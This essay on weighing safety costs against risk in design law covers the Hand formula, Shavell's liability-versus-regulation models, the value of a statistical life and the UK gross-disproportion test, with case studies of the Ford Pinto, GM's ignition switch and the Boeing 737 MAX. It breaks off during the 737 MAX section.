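# Cost trade-offs in safety-critical design and when the law should override them

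## How cost enters a safety decision, and what a mandate changes

Safety-critical systems are those whose failure can kill or injure people or do severe damage, such as cars, aircraft, railways, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and now some AI systems. Designers decide how much to spend on safety when they choose how thick to make a wall, how many sensors to fit, and whether to add redundancy (a second means of doing a safety task in case the first fails). If they choose a cheaper measure, a legislature or regulator may impose a mandate, a legal requirement that designers or operators must meet regardless of their own cost calculations. Or it may leave the choice to them and rely on liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, which courts enforce. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over which works better, starting from how a designer decides when to stop spending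 on safety.

### Where a designer stops

No design is as safe as money could make it, because each further measure tends to reduce risk less for the same money than the one before. Suppose a carmaker can fit three devices to a model that will sell a million cars, and each device costs 10 million dollars across the fleet. The first prevents eight deaths over the life of the cars, the second prevents two, and the third has an even chance of preventing one. The maker pays 1.25 million dollars per death avoided for the first device, 5 million for the second and 20 million for the third. Only stopping an activity brings its risk to zero, and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote mainly for its own new staff, lists among common fallacies the belief that a properly controlled risk will produce no accidents.

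Money spent on the third device cannot be spent on something else. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends cost-benefit analysis as a way to estimate how much a society wants to devote to reducing risks to life when its resources are limited. This analysis compares what a measure costs with the money value of the harm it prevents. Officials who applied it consistently would spend more on some risks and less on others.

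The best-known legal version of the comparison comes from a harbour accident. In January 1944 the barge Anna C, carrying flour that belonged to the United States, lay at a pier in New York. As Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* relates the facts, a tug needed to get through, and its crew and employees of another company retied the barge's lines. The barge broke loose, crashed and sank. Her owner employed an attendant, but he was not on board. Was the owner partly at fault for leaving her empty? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered with what lawyers now call the Hand formula. An owner should take a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability P of the accident multiplied by the loss L:

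B < P × L

An attendant's daily wages are small. A loose barge in a crowded wartime harbour is likely enough to do serious damage that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Hand considered a single precaution, but a designer usually has to decide how much to spend on care. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Steven Shavell, 1983) states this problem algebraically. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if the accident happens. The best level of care is the x that minimizes x + p(x)h. This amounts to applying the Hand formula to each additional dollar, because at the best level one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, and any dollar beyond that reduces it by less.

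### A price for a death avoided

Applying either version to a measure that prevents deaths requires putting a money value on those deaths. Agencies mostly use the value of a statistical life, the sum assigned to preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay for small reductions in risk or accept for small increases. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) starts from the observation that people already consider safety in private decisions, such as which job to take and which product to buy. Suppose a job pays 1,420 dollars a year more than a safer one and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year. Ten thousand people in that job together accept an extra 14.2 million dollars a year for one additional expected death, so the implied value of a statistical life is 14.2 million dollars.

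The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), effective from March 2026, values a statistical life at 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was 9.1 million dollars. It has since risen with prices and real incomes, while the method has stayed the same.

The dollar value placed on a death depends on policy as well as data. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, adopted guidance that valued a child's death at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million. The economist W. Kip Viscusi had told the commission that its approach had "no sound rationale", a comment cited in the commission's Federal Register notice (2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew the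 doubling in February 2026, partly because it made safety rules easier to attack in court. The same guard on the same toy could therefore pass a cost-benefit test in 2025 and fail it in 2026.

Wages and prices show what people accept in exchange for small risks they take more or less knowingly. Officials also use this evidence to value risks that a stranger's design decision imposes on people who had no say in it. The evidence is weaker for those risks.

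### The British rule of gross disproportion

British law weights the comparison between cost and risk in favour of safety. Mr Edwards, a miner, died when a section of underground roadway collapsed on him, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts that the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. But the Coal Mines Act 1911 put an absolute duty on mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (CASCAIDr, 2017) explains that an owner in breach could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. The Court of Appeal held in 1949 that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble, and is excused only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

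The British rule differs from the Hand formula in two ways. The owner has to prove its case, whereas an American plaintiff has to prove the owner's negligence. The owner also has to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefits. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as HSE explains to its staff, a firm adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. HSE also tells inspectors to ignore whether a particular firm can afford the measure, and to refuse a less protective option, even a significantly cheaper one, if the more protective option passes the gross-disproportion test.

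HSE has no formula for how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate, though it holds that the permitted disproportion should grow with the risk. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, with a death valued at £1,336,800, removing the risk over that time is worth £9,283. The checklist treats a disproportion factor above 10 as unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

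That result is smaller than most people would guess for a measure that saves 20 lives. It is also hard to reconcile with HSE's simpler illustration for new staff, in which spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is "obviously proportionate". Whether it is proportionate depends on the probability of the explosion, which the illustration leaves out. At the chemical plant's odds, the expected loss from 150 deaths is about £50,000 over 25 years, and ten times that is £500,000, half the cost of the measure. The factor of 10 matters less than the estimate of how often the plant explodes, which engineers know least well. HSE accepts that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a firm whose costs exceed the limit by less than that has not made a compelling case for doing nothing.

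SHP, a British health-and-safety magazine, reports that Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test as unjustified in his lead judgment in *Baker*, a later case on the old Factories Act. HSE still bases its guidance on the test.

### A 10-dollar part on a million cars

The calculations so far have counted every death at full value, but a firm doesn't have to. The second of the carmaker's three devices costs 10 dollars per car, so fitting it to a million cars costs 10 million dollars. It prevents two deaths. At 13 million dollars per death, a round figure slightly below the Department of Transportation's current one, the benefit is 26 million dollars, which leaves society with a net gain of 16 million dollars.

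Now suppose that the firm expects, for each death, a 30% chance of having to pay 5 million dollars. Two deaths cost it 2 × 0.3 × 5 million, or 3 million. The part would save the firm 3 million and cost it 10 million, so a firm that looks only at its own accounts leaves it out. Nobody in the firm has to make a mistake for this to happen. (Ford's notorious Pinto calculation also set a cost per vehicle against a price per death, though with a different price.)

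Two separate discounts produce the 3 million, and it helps to take them one at a time.

| What the firm expects after each death | Expected payout for two deaths | Does the 10-million-dollar part pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain payment of 13 million | 26 million | Yes |
| Certain payment of 5 million | 10 million | Breaks even |
| 30% chance of paying 13 million | 7.8 million | No |
| 30% chance of paying 5 million | 3 million | No |

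Shavell built both discounts into his model. A firm under liability minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues it and y is the value of everything it owns. The firm takes too little care if q is below 1 or y is below h. The car example adds a third possibility, that courts award less than h even against a rich defendant. Awards for a death are often based on lost earnings, which can be low for a child or a pensioner.

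The law has to make the firm pay because buyers cannot see the risk. If the two people who would die are among the buyers, the part is worth 26 dollars to each buyer (two chances in a million, at 13 million dollars a life) and costs 10. Buyers who knew this would insist on the part, and the firm would fit it to keep their business. But they may know roughly how dangerous cars are on average without knowing whether this model has a sound bracket behind the panel, and a maker that fits the better bracket cannot charge for something its customers cannot check. Buyers who underestimate the risk may also turn the part down. A buyer who guesses the risk at a third of its true size values the part at less than 9 dollars, which is below its cost.

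If the two who die are pedestrians, better information does not help much, because even a perfectly informed buyer who cares only about the people in the car will pay nothing to protect them. Economists call such deaths an external harm, and here only liability makes the firm pay for them.

Liability then depends on proof. Suppose ten people would have died in such crashes anyway, and leaving the part out raises the number to twelve. For each death, the chance that the missing part made the difference is one in six. A court that asks whether the missing part more probably than not caused the death, and has no other evidence, will reject all twelve claims. The firm's decision caused two deaths, but its expected payout is zero. Judges can offset a low chance of payment by raising the award when a claim succeeds, but this only works if some claims succeed. With a 30% chance of payment, the firm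 would face the right incentive if it paid about 43 million dollars for each proven death.

Liability also deters too little when a firm cannot pay the damages. A workshop with $2 million in assets can lose at most $2 million, however many people its part kills, so its owners have no financial reason to spend more on safety than is needed to protect that sum. Large carmakers seldom come near this limit, but small suppliers do, and so might any firm whose worst accident would cost far more than the firm is worth. For this reason, the limit comes up in proposals to rely on liability and insurance for AI developers.

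A mandate removes all of these discounts. The firm now compares the 10 million dollars with the cost of breaking the law instead of with 3 million, and its rivals have to buy the part too. The regulator must now do the original calculation of whether the part is worth its cost.

### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that decide whether regulation or liability will better balance the cost of safety against the risk: whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, whether those parties could pay in full for the harm, whether they might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

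Knowledge usually favours liability, which leaves the decision with the firm that knows the product. In his 1983 model, Shavell shows that an authority that cannot tell one firm's risk from another's has to set a single standard, and that the best it can do is the level of care that would suit the average firm. Firms with below-average risk then do too much and the dangerous ones do too little. In the car-part example, a second model, also of a million cars, might have a sturdier frame, so that the part would prevent half a death across the fleet. The benefit there would be 6.5 million dollars against a cost of 10 million. A regulator who sees only the two fleets together would find a benefit of 32.5 million for 20 million and require the part on both, wasting 3.5 million on the second.

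A regulator can also know more about a risk than the firms it regulates. A carmaker sees the crashes of its own cars, while a regulator that collects reports from every carmaker may notice a hazard too rare to show up in one firm's records. Shavell extends the model to a case in which the regulator knows about a part of the risk that firms don't, and regulation can then correct firms that underestimate the risk.

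Liability is weaker when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes or may not be sued, but neither problem matters where the law controls the design directly. The comparison is less clear-cut for administrative cost. Regulators have to check firms whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts look only at cases in which someone has been harmed. Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that this makes liability for negligence inherently cheaper to enforce, and that courts can therefore afford to examine conduct in more detail than inspectors do. But a trial over why a car crashed may take years, whereas checking whether it has a particular part takes a minute.

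Shavell concluded that societies are broadly sensible in leaving typical private accidents mainly to the courts and regulating hazards to health and the environment, where harm is often large, scattered and hard to trace. This conclusion is about the overall pattern, so some mandates may still cost more than they return, and there may be hazards that neither regulators nor courts have dealt with.

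A legislature can combine liability with a safety standard. In the 1983 model this is often the best arrangement, with the standard set lower than it would be if regulation were used alone. The standard raises the care of firms that liability would leave too careless, and the threat of suit leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. One method is enough only at the extremes. Liability suffices if firms always face suit and can always pay, and the standard suffices if they hardly ever pay.

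Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, disagree with Shavell about combining regulation with liability. Shavell considers continued exposure to lawsuits useful because he is concerned that firms will take too little care. Schwartzstein and Shleifer are concerned that this exposure will discourage too much useful activity. Courts make mistakes, and a firm that cannot predict them may decide not to enter a market or launch a product that would have done more good than harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer therefore propose safety standards that reduce the penalties on firms that comply, and in some situations shield them from suit entirely. Which view is right for a given industry depends on how often courts err in its cases and how much the public would lose if firms stayed away, and neither model provides those numbers.

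### Four kinds of rule

In these models, "regulation" means a required level of care. Real rules take different forms, and each form requires the regulator to know something different. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules about technology, performance and management. These correspond to the first three kinds below, and the fourth is disclosure.

A design standard specifies which part or method a firm must use, as in the rule that cars must have seat belts. To write that rule well, the regulator has to know that the belt works, that it is worth its cost in every vehicle the rule covers, and that nothing better is available. Something better may appear a few years later. But the rule is simple to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a car has belts.

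A performance standard sets the required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, a standard might require a car's brakes to stop it within a set distance from a set speed. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, draw the same contrast for pollution, between requiring a level of emissions and requiring a specified control technology. The sturdier car in the example could meet a performance standard without the 10-dollar part, which avoids the waste of a uniform design rule. But the regulator needs both a target and a test, and the test is hard to design when the harm is rare. Nobody can observe two deaths per million cars before the cars are on the road, so the regulator has to choose a laboratory measurement as a proxy for those deaths, and firms will design their cars to pass that test.

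A process rule requires a procedure, such as a written safety plan or an outside audit, without fixing the result. For example, some food factories must write down where contamination could enter and how they will check for it. Coglianese and Lazer described this approach in an earlier working paper as a transfer of discretion from the government to the firm. It suits hazards that differ from plant to plant and that the firm understands best. The regulator needs less engineering knowledge but must be able to tell a serious plan from one written only to satisfy the rule. Coglianese and Lazer note that what counts as good management is ambiguous, and that regulators need to step in at several stages of production. A process rule is also weak when the problem is the firm's incentives, because a carmaker could write an excellent plan, weigh 3 million dollars against 10 million in it, and still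 leave the part out.

A disclosure rule requires firms to publish or report information, such as a nutrition label. The regulator needs to know which facts readers can use and have some way to catch false ones, but it does not need to know the right level of safety. An accurate risk label might be enough for the car buyer, who would pay up to 26 dollars for the part, but it would do little for the pedestrian, who buys nothing. Published reports of failures can help the pedestrian's family by giving them evidence, which raises the firm's 30% chance of having to pay. But at 5 million dollars a death, even if the firm were certain to pay, its liability would only equal the cost of the part.

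## Ford's fuel tanks and General Motors' ignition switch

The carmaker in the example above left out a 10-dollar part because it expected to pay for only a fraction of the deaths. Ford and General Motors (GM) are the two real firms that critics most often accuse of doing this. Ford's case concerns the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. GM's concerns an ignition switch in several small models, the first from 2003. In both cases, people died because the company had not made a cheap change. But neither case fits very well with the popular story that managers weighed the cost of a part against the cost of a death.

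### Where Ford put the tank

Most of what is known about the Pinto's design comes from the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the best-known lawsuit over the car. Because Ford was challenging a jury's verdict, the judges resolved every conflict in the evidence in favour of the plaintiffs, so their account presents the strongest version of the case against Ford.

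Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968, aiming for a car that would weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and sell for no more than $2,000. The work was rushed, and the stylists settled the shape before the engineers had done their usual studies. European and Japanese makers preferred to put the tank of a small car above the rear axle. The Pinto's shape required the tank to go behind the axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to crumple before an impact reached it. The rear bumper was little more than a chrome strip, and the body lacked the reinforcing members that Ford's overseas cars had. The housing in the middle of the axle had a flange and a row of exposed bolt heads, which could puncture the tank if a collision pushed it forward.

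In Ford's crash tests, the fuel tank failed at 21 miles per hour. Modified cars passed at similar or higher speeds, and the court listed what the modifications would have cost.

| Version of the car | Added cost per car | Rear impact |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | None | Tank punctured in tests at 21 mph |
| Reinforced rear, smooth axle housing, better bumper, eight more inches of crumple space | $15.30 | Safe at 34 to 38 mph |
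| The same, plus a shield or a bladder for the tank | About $18 to $23 | Safe at 40 to 45 mph |
| Tank above the rear axle | About $5 to $10 | Safe at 50 mph or more |

In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto's driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was disfigured for life. By the court's figures, the $15.30 package would probably have kept the fuel in the tank.

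The most protective change was also one of the cheapest, so the price of parts cannot fully explain why Ford did not make it. Moving the tank would have meant changing a body shape that Ford had already settled. Cost did determine the timing of other changes. At a product review meeting in April 1971, managers discussed a report on what a proposed federal fuel-system rule would cost. The report recommended delaying a protective "flak suit" or bladder, at $4 to $8 a car, until 1976 on all the affected models, which would save $10.9 million in 1974 and 1975. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash testing, testified that top management knew the tank was vulnerable and went ahead because of the savings.

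Other small cars had similar weaknesses. In 1973, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran cars into the backs of parked ones at almost 40 miles per hour. A Chevrolet Vega's shock-absorber bracket pierced its fuel tank, and a Pinto's axle housing tore its tank open. But the Pinto had already failed Ford's tests at about half that speed.

### The 1973 memo

The accusation that made the case famous came from a magazine. Mother Jones, in *Pinto Madness* (1977), charged that Ford had waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because an internal cost-benefit analysis had shown that they would not pay. It also printed the sums from a Ford memorandum of 1973, as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

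| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The costs were nearly three times the benefits. Readers took this to mean that Ford had put a dollar value on its customers' lives and decided to let them die in fires.

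Gary Schwartz, a law professor, rebutted that reading in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. The memo dealt with fuel leaking after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were cars and light trucks from every manufacturer in the American market. Ford's analysts had prepared the figures for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, which was considering a rollover test. They were therefore estimating what a national rule would cost and save, as a regulator would, not what Ford might pay in lawsuits. The dates also rule out the popular version, since Ford built Gray's car in October 1971 and she died before anyone wrote the memo. Schwartz also reviewed the deaths in rear-end Pinto fires, and WardsAuto, a trade magazine that had repeated the story of the exploding Pinto, published a correction based on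 his work.

Sources disagree on where the $200,000 came from. AGSM, an Australian business school, attributes it in a teaching case to NHTSA, as Schwartz did. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, relies on Schwartz for the rollover point but traces the figure to what courts typically awarded the estate of someone killed. The two accounts differ little in substance. Lost productivity makes up $173,000 of the total in AGSM's breakdown, and court awards also rest mainly on lost earnings, so the figure is not a value of a statistical life under either account.

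Ford's analysts correctly applied the regulator's value for a death, but that value was far too low, and it decided the result. With the memo's other entries unchanged, the rollover change breaks even if a death is valued at about $690,000. American consumer prices have risen roughly sevenfold since 1973, so that is around $5 million today, well below the Department of Transportation's current figure of $14.2 million. People earned less in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but probably still enough to justify the change.

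Much of the accusation holds without the memo. Ford knew from its own tests that the tank failed at low speed, and it delayed some fixes that cost only a few dollars in order to save money. The California Court of Appeal described this as "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". However, the passages that the court printed from the 1971 report give a saving but no estimate of deaths. As far as they show, Ford did not estimate deaths when it decided about its own car. Its estimate was in the memo, which it wrote for the regulator about rollovers.

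### The verdict, the standard and the recall

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation, which fell to about $2.5 million once the court deducted what others had already paid him. It also awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The appeal judges upheld that sum with an argument similar to Shavell's. They reasoned that a manufacturer may find it cheaper to treat ordinary damages as a cost of doing business than to fix the defect, so the court has to award more than the loss in the case before it.

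The $3.5 million award was probably not enough to deter Ford. It was about 0.05% of the company's net worth. (The opinion says 0.005%, which is an arithmetic error.) It was also less than a third of the $10.9 million that Ford's staff expected to save by the delay, though other injured people could sue too. Federal fines were an even weaker deterrent, because they were capped at $800,000 for a related series of violations. Indiana also prosecuted Ford after three teenage girls died in a 1973 Pinto, but the jury acquitted the company. Ford had gotten the trial moved some fifty miles to escape local prejudice, according to Epstein, a University of Chicago law professor.

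The federal rule under discussion in 1971 was a performance standard that would have required cars to withstand a crash into a fixed barrier without significant fuel leakage, at 20 miles per hour for cars built in 1972 and 30 for those built from January 1973. The Pinto as designed could not pass the 20-mile-per-hour test. If NHTSA had kept to that timetable, Ford would have had to fix the car from January 1972 regardless of its own cost calculations, though that was too late for the one Gray had bought. NHTSA waited instead. The existing rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 301, had covered only frontal crashes since 1968, and most cars already met it. NHTSA added a rollover test for the 1976 model year and a rear-impact test, at 30 miles per hour, for 1977. Ford had been planning its modifications around the expected dates, so a year's delay in the rule could save it a year of the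 modifications' cost.

In *Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 301-75, Fuel System Integrity*, a review for NHTSA, Parsons (1983) compared fire rates in police accident records from five states for cars built before and after the upgrade. He estimated that the upgrade prevented 400 deaths, 520 serious injuries and 6,500 fires a year and cost $8.50 a car, or $85 million a year, which is about $212,000 per death avoided. Even at the values in Ford's memo, preventing the deaths and serious injuries alone was worth $115 million a year, so the standard as a whole passes the cost-benefit test that the rollover change alone had failed.

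In a later evaluation, NHTSA again found fewer fires in cars but no effect on deaths, which casts doubt on the earlier estimate of 400 deaths. NHTSA also noted that crash records do not allow analysts to separate people killed by fire from people killed by the impact. If the later result is right, the rule reduced fires and prevented an uncertain number of burns, which makes its value much harder to establish.

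NHTSA's investigators concluded that Pintos from the 1971 to 1976 model years had leaked fuel and caught fire in moderate-speed rear-end collisions, causing deaths and burn injuries. In 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars already on the road. The courts finally resolved Grimshaw's case in 1981, nine years after the accident.

### The switch that turned itself off

The GM defect was an ignition switch with too little resistance to hold the key reliably in the "run" position. A jolt could turn the key while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and power steering. The airbags might then not inflate if the car crashed.

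GM accepted an ignition switch that turned more easily than its own specification allowed. According to a letter from the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, GM considered two designs for the 2003 Saturn Ion in 2001. It chose the one with a short spring and plunger, which turned easily, over one with a longer spring and plunger that held the key more firmly. GM later used the same switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars.

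Drivers complained of stalling, and GM's engineers looked at remedies. In 2005 an engineering manager told colleagues by email that a changed switch would cost 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for production machinery, according to press reports that Viscusi cites. GM turned the fix down because it did not see an acceptable business case for it. Fitting the better switch to all 1.37 million cars in the first two batches that GM eventually recalled would have cost about $1.6 million, although GM had already built some of those cars by 2005. The Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.1 million in its 2012 figures, so the change would have been worth making if it had a one-in-five chance of saving one person over the life of the whole fleet.

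GM's engineers did not see it that way because they had classified the fault as a matter of customer "convenience". The proposed changes went to GM committees that considered changes to vehicles in production. One of these, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, the internal investigation that GM commissioned, explains that they were there to recognise when a problem in one system affected another. The switch fault was such a problem because it disabled the airbags.

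In 2006 GM began using the longer, firmer plunger after all, but it did not announce the change or give the part a new number. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* calls this a "silent remedy". The change made new cars safer but left the old switch in cars already on the road. Anyone investigating why older and newer Cobalts behaved differently would have found the same part number for both. GM later had to recall another 823,788 vehicles because mechanics, who could also confuse the two switches, might have installed the old one during repairs.

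GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, later told Congress that by 2007 the company had estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. It did not order one then. GM notified NHTSA of the defect on 7 February 2014, initially covering 619,122 cars. It first linked 13 deaths to the switch, but the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015 and eventually accepted 124. NHTSA fined the company $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report the defect, and in 2015 GM forfeited $900 million in a settlement with the Justice Department.

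### A trade, or a failure to connect

GM's 2005 refusal is hard to explain by supposing that the company knew people would die and decided that saving them cost too much. If GM expected to lose $1.5 million per death, like the firm in the earlier example, two expected deaths would cost it more than the $1.6 million fix, so even a perfectly selfish company that understood the switch would have changed it.

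The 2007 decision fits better, because at 13 deaths the same firm would expect to pay about $20 million, a fifth of the cost of the recall, and would keep quiet. Viscusi shows that the recall was nonetheless worth its cost to society, since preventing 13 deaths at $9.1 million each is worth $118 million. The margin is thin. A recall in 2007 could not have saved anyone who had already died, and removing three deaths from the count would make the cost exceed the benefit. With the 50 deaths accepted by early 2015, the benefit is $455 million, well above the cost. But there is no public sign that GM did either calculation. All the company's known estimates covered the cost of the remedy, and none put a number on the deaths. The same was true of the printed parts of Ford's 1971 report.

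Valukas favoured the other explanation, that nobody in the organisation had connected the relevant information. He wrote that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees" (quoted in *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, a 2014 notice from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors) and that he could not establish who had made the decisions. He found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. GM staff called it the "GM nod" when everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done, knowing that nobody would do it, and the "GM salute" when they crossed their arms and pointed at each other. Insurance Journal (2014) highlighted the report's account of a safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

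This account warrants caution, partly because Valukas was chairman of a law firm that acted for GM. The Center for Auto Safety also complained that he had interviewed nobody about the 2001 choice of switch, and that he ignored 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled models that GM itself had reported to NHTSA. In a further letter, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) said that such reports had revealed the switch deaths as early as 2004. The claims did not prove that the switch was to blame, but they gave GM good reason to investigate. In discussions that began by 2010, GM's lawyers had also heard warnings that the company could face punitive damages.

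The explanation that best fits the record combines parts of both. Probably nobody at GM in 2005 consciously chose to risk lives to save 90 cents, but the company had made it difficult for anyone to discover that this was the trade-off. An internal memo told staff to avoid "judgment words" in their reports, including "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and "safety", so an engineer who followed it could hardly have described the switch accurately.

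Viscusi thinks that the Pinto case and others like it taught GM this caution. In 1973 a GM analysis of fuel-fed fires had also valued a death at $200,000, and concluded that preventing all such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Plaintiffs' lawyers later showed the analysis to juries, which awarded punitive damages of $101 million in one case and $4.8 billion in another. In his view, carmakers learned that a written comparison of cost and risk was more dangerous to them than no comparison. Viscusi calls this a reasonable hypothesis and admits that nobody has established the causal link. He proposes legal protection for companies that carry out such analyses and value lives properly. But that protection could also keep evidence from a future plaintiff like Richard Grimshaw, and the jury would have to trust the company's account of how carefully it had weighed the risk.

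### What a rule could have caught

The Pinto had the kind of defect that is easy to catch with a performance standard. The hazard was known, engineers could reproduce it by running a car into a wall, and the proposed test did not require anyone at Ford to admit a problem. Liability law addressed the defect only after people had burned, through a trial and an appeal that lasted years.

The switch is a harder case. A rule setting a minimum force for turning ignition keys would have kept it out of production, but a regulator would have had to think of it, and GM's own cross-disciplinary committee had failed to connect the key with the airbags. An ordinary crash test would not have revealed the defect, because the key is normally still in the "run" position when a test car hits the barrier.

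GM was already under a disclosure rule, but the rule did not work. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five days of determining that a defect is related to safety. The five-day period does not begin until the company makes that determination, and GM had discouraged its staff from writing either "defect" or "safety". NHTSA also had some of the evidence, including GM's reports of claims, and its officials raised fatal crashes involving the switch at meetings with the company in 2007.

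The penalty was weak too. At $9.1 million each, the $35 million limit covered fewer than four of the 124 deaths. Liability could have made up the difference, but GM had gone through bankruptcy in 2009, and the reorganised company argued that this shielded it from some of the claims. This meant that even one of the world's largest carmakers might not pay in full.

A more modest procedural rule might have worked better than any of these. If GM had been required to give every altered part a new number and tell NHTSA why it made the change, people outside the company would have learned about the 2006 switch eight years before the recall. The rule would have had to cover every part, because GM had classified the switch as a convenience item and a rule limited to safety parts would have missed it.

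## The Boeing 737 MAX and its single sensor

American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, so nobody outside GM had to approve its ignition switch before the cars went on sale. Aircraft makers, however, need the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve a design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, one faulty sensor had led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, although the aircraft carried a second sensor that could have exposed the error.

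The fullest account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and it argues a case against Boeing and the FAA, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and slides and from interviews with the managers who ran the programme.

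### New engines on an old airframe

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's European rival, launched the A320neo, a version of its small airliner with new engines expected to burn up to 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft for the end of the decade, and the head of its airliner division told staff in January 2011 that it was hard to find a compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August Boeing had launched the re-engined 737. An industry analyst estimated at the time that a new design would cost about $10 billion and putting new engines on the 737 about $3 billion.

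The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground. To fit the MAX's larger engines under the wings, Boeing's engineers had to mount them further forward and higher, which in some conditions made the nose more likely to pitch upwards. An aircraft that pitches up too far can stall, which means its wings stop producing enough lift.

Boeing dealt with the problem through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS used the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without a command from the pilot. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used readings from only one.

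### A million dollars an aircraft

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. This training costs airlines money and takes pilots off the schedule, so an aircraft that doesn't require it is easier to sell. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer, agreeing to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

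Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, called avoiding simulator training a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading that pilots could check against the measured one, as on Boeing's larger 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. That June, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

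The same goal may help to explain the single sensor. The second one was already on the aircraft, so using it required no new hardware. But software that compares two readings can tell only that they disagree, and not which of them is wrong. The safe response is to switch MCAS off and warn the crew, who then have to know what MCAS does and how the aircraft handles without it. That would have been something new to teach. This is an inference from Boeing's incentives, and its engineers may simply have thought that one sensor was good enough. (Two sensors can also fail for the same reason, a problem that returns with robotaxis.)

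### The pilot as backup

FAA guidance grades each failure by its effect, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. No single failure may cause a catastrophic effect, so a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs a backup. A function whose failure is graded major can depend on one sensor if the sensor is reliable enough. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had graded a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major.

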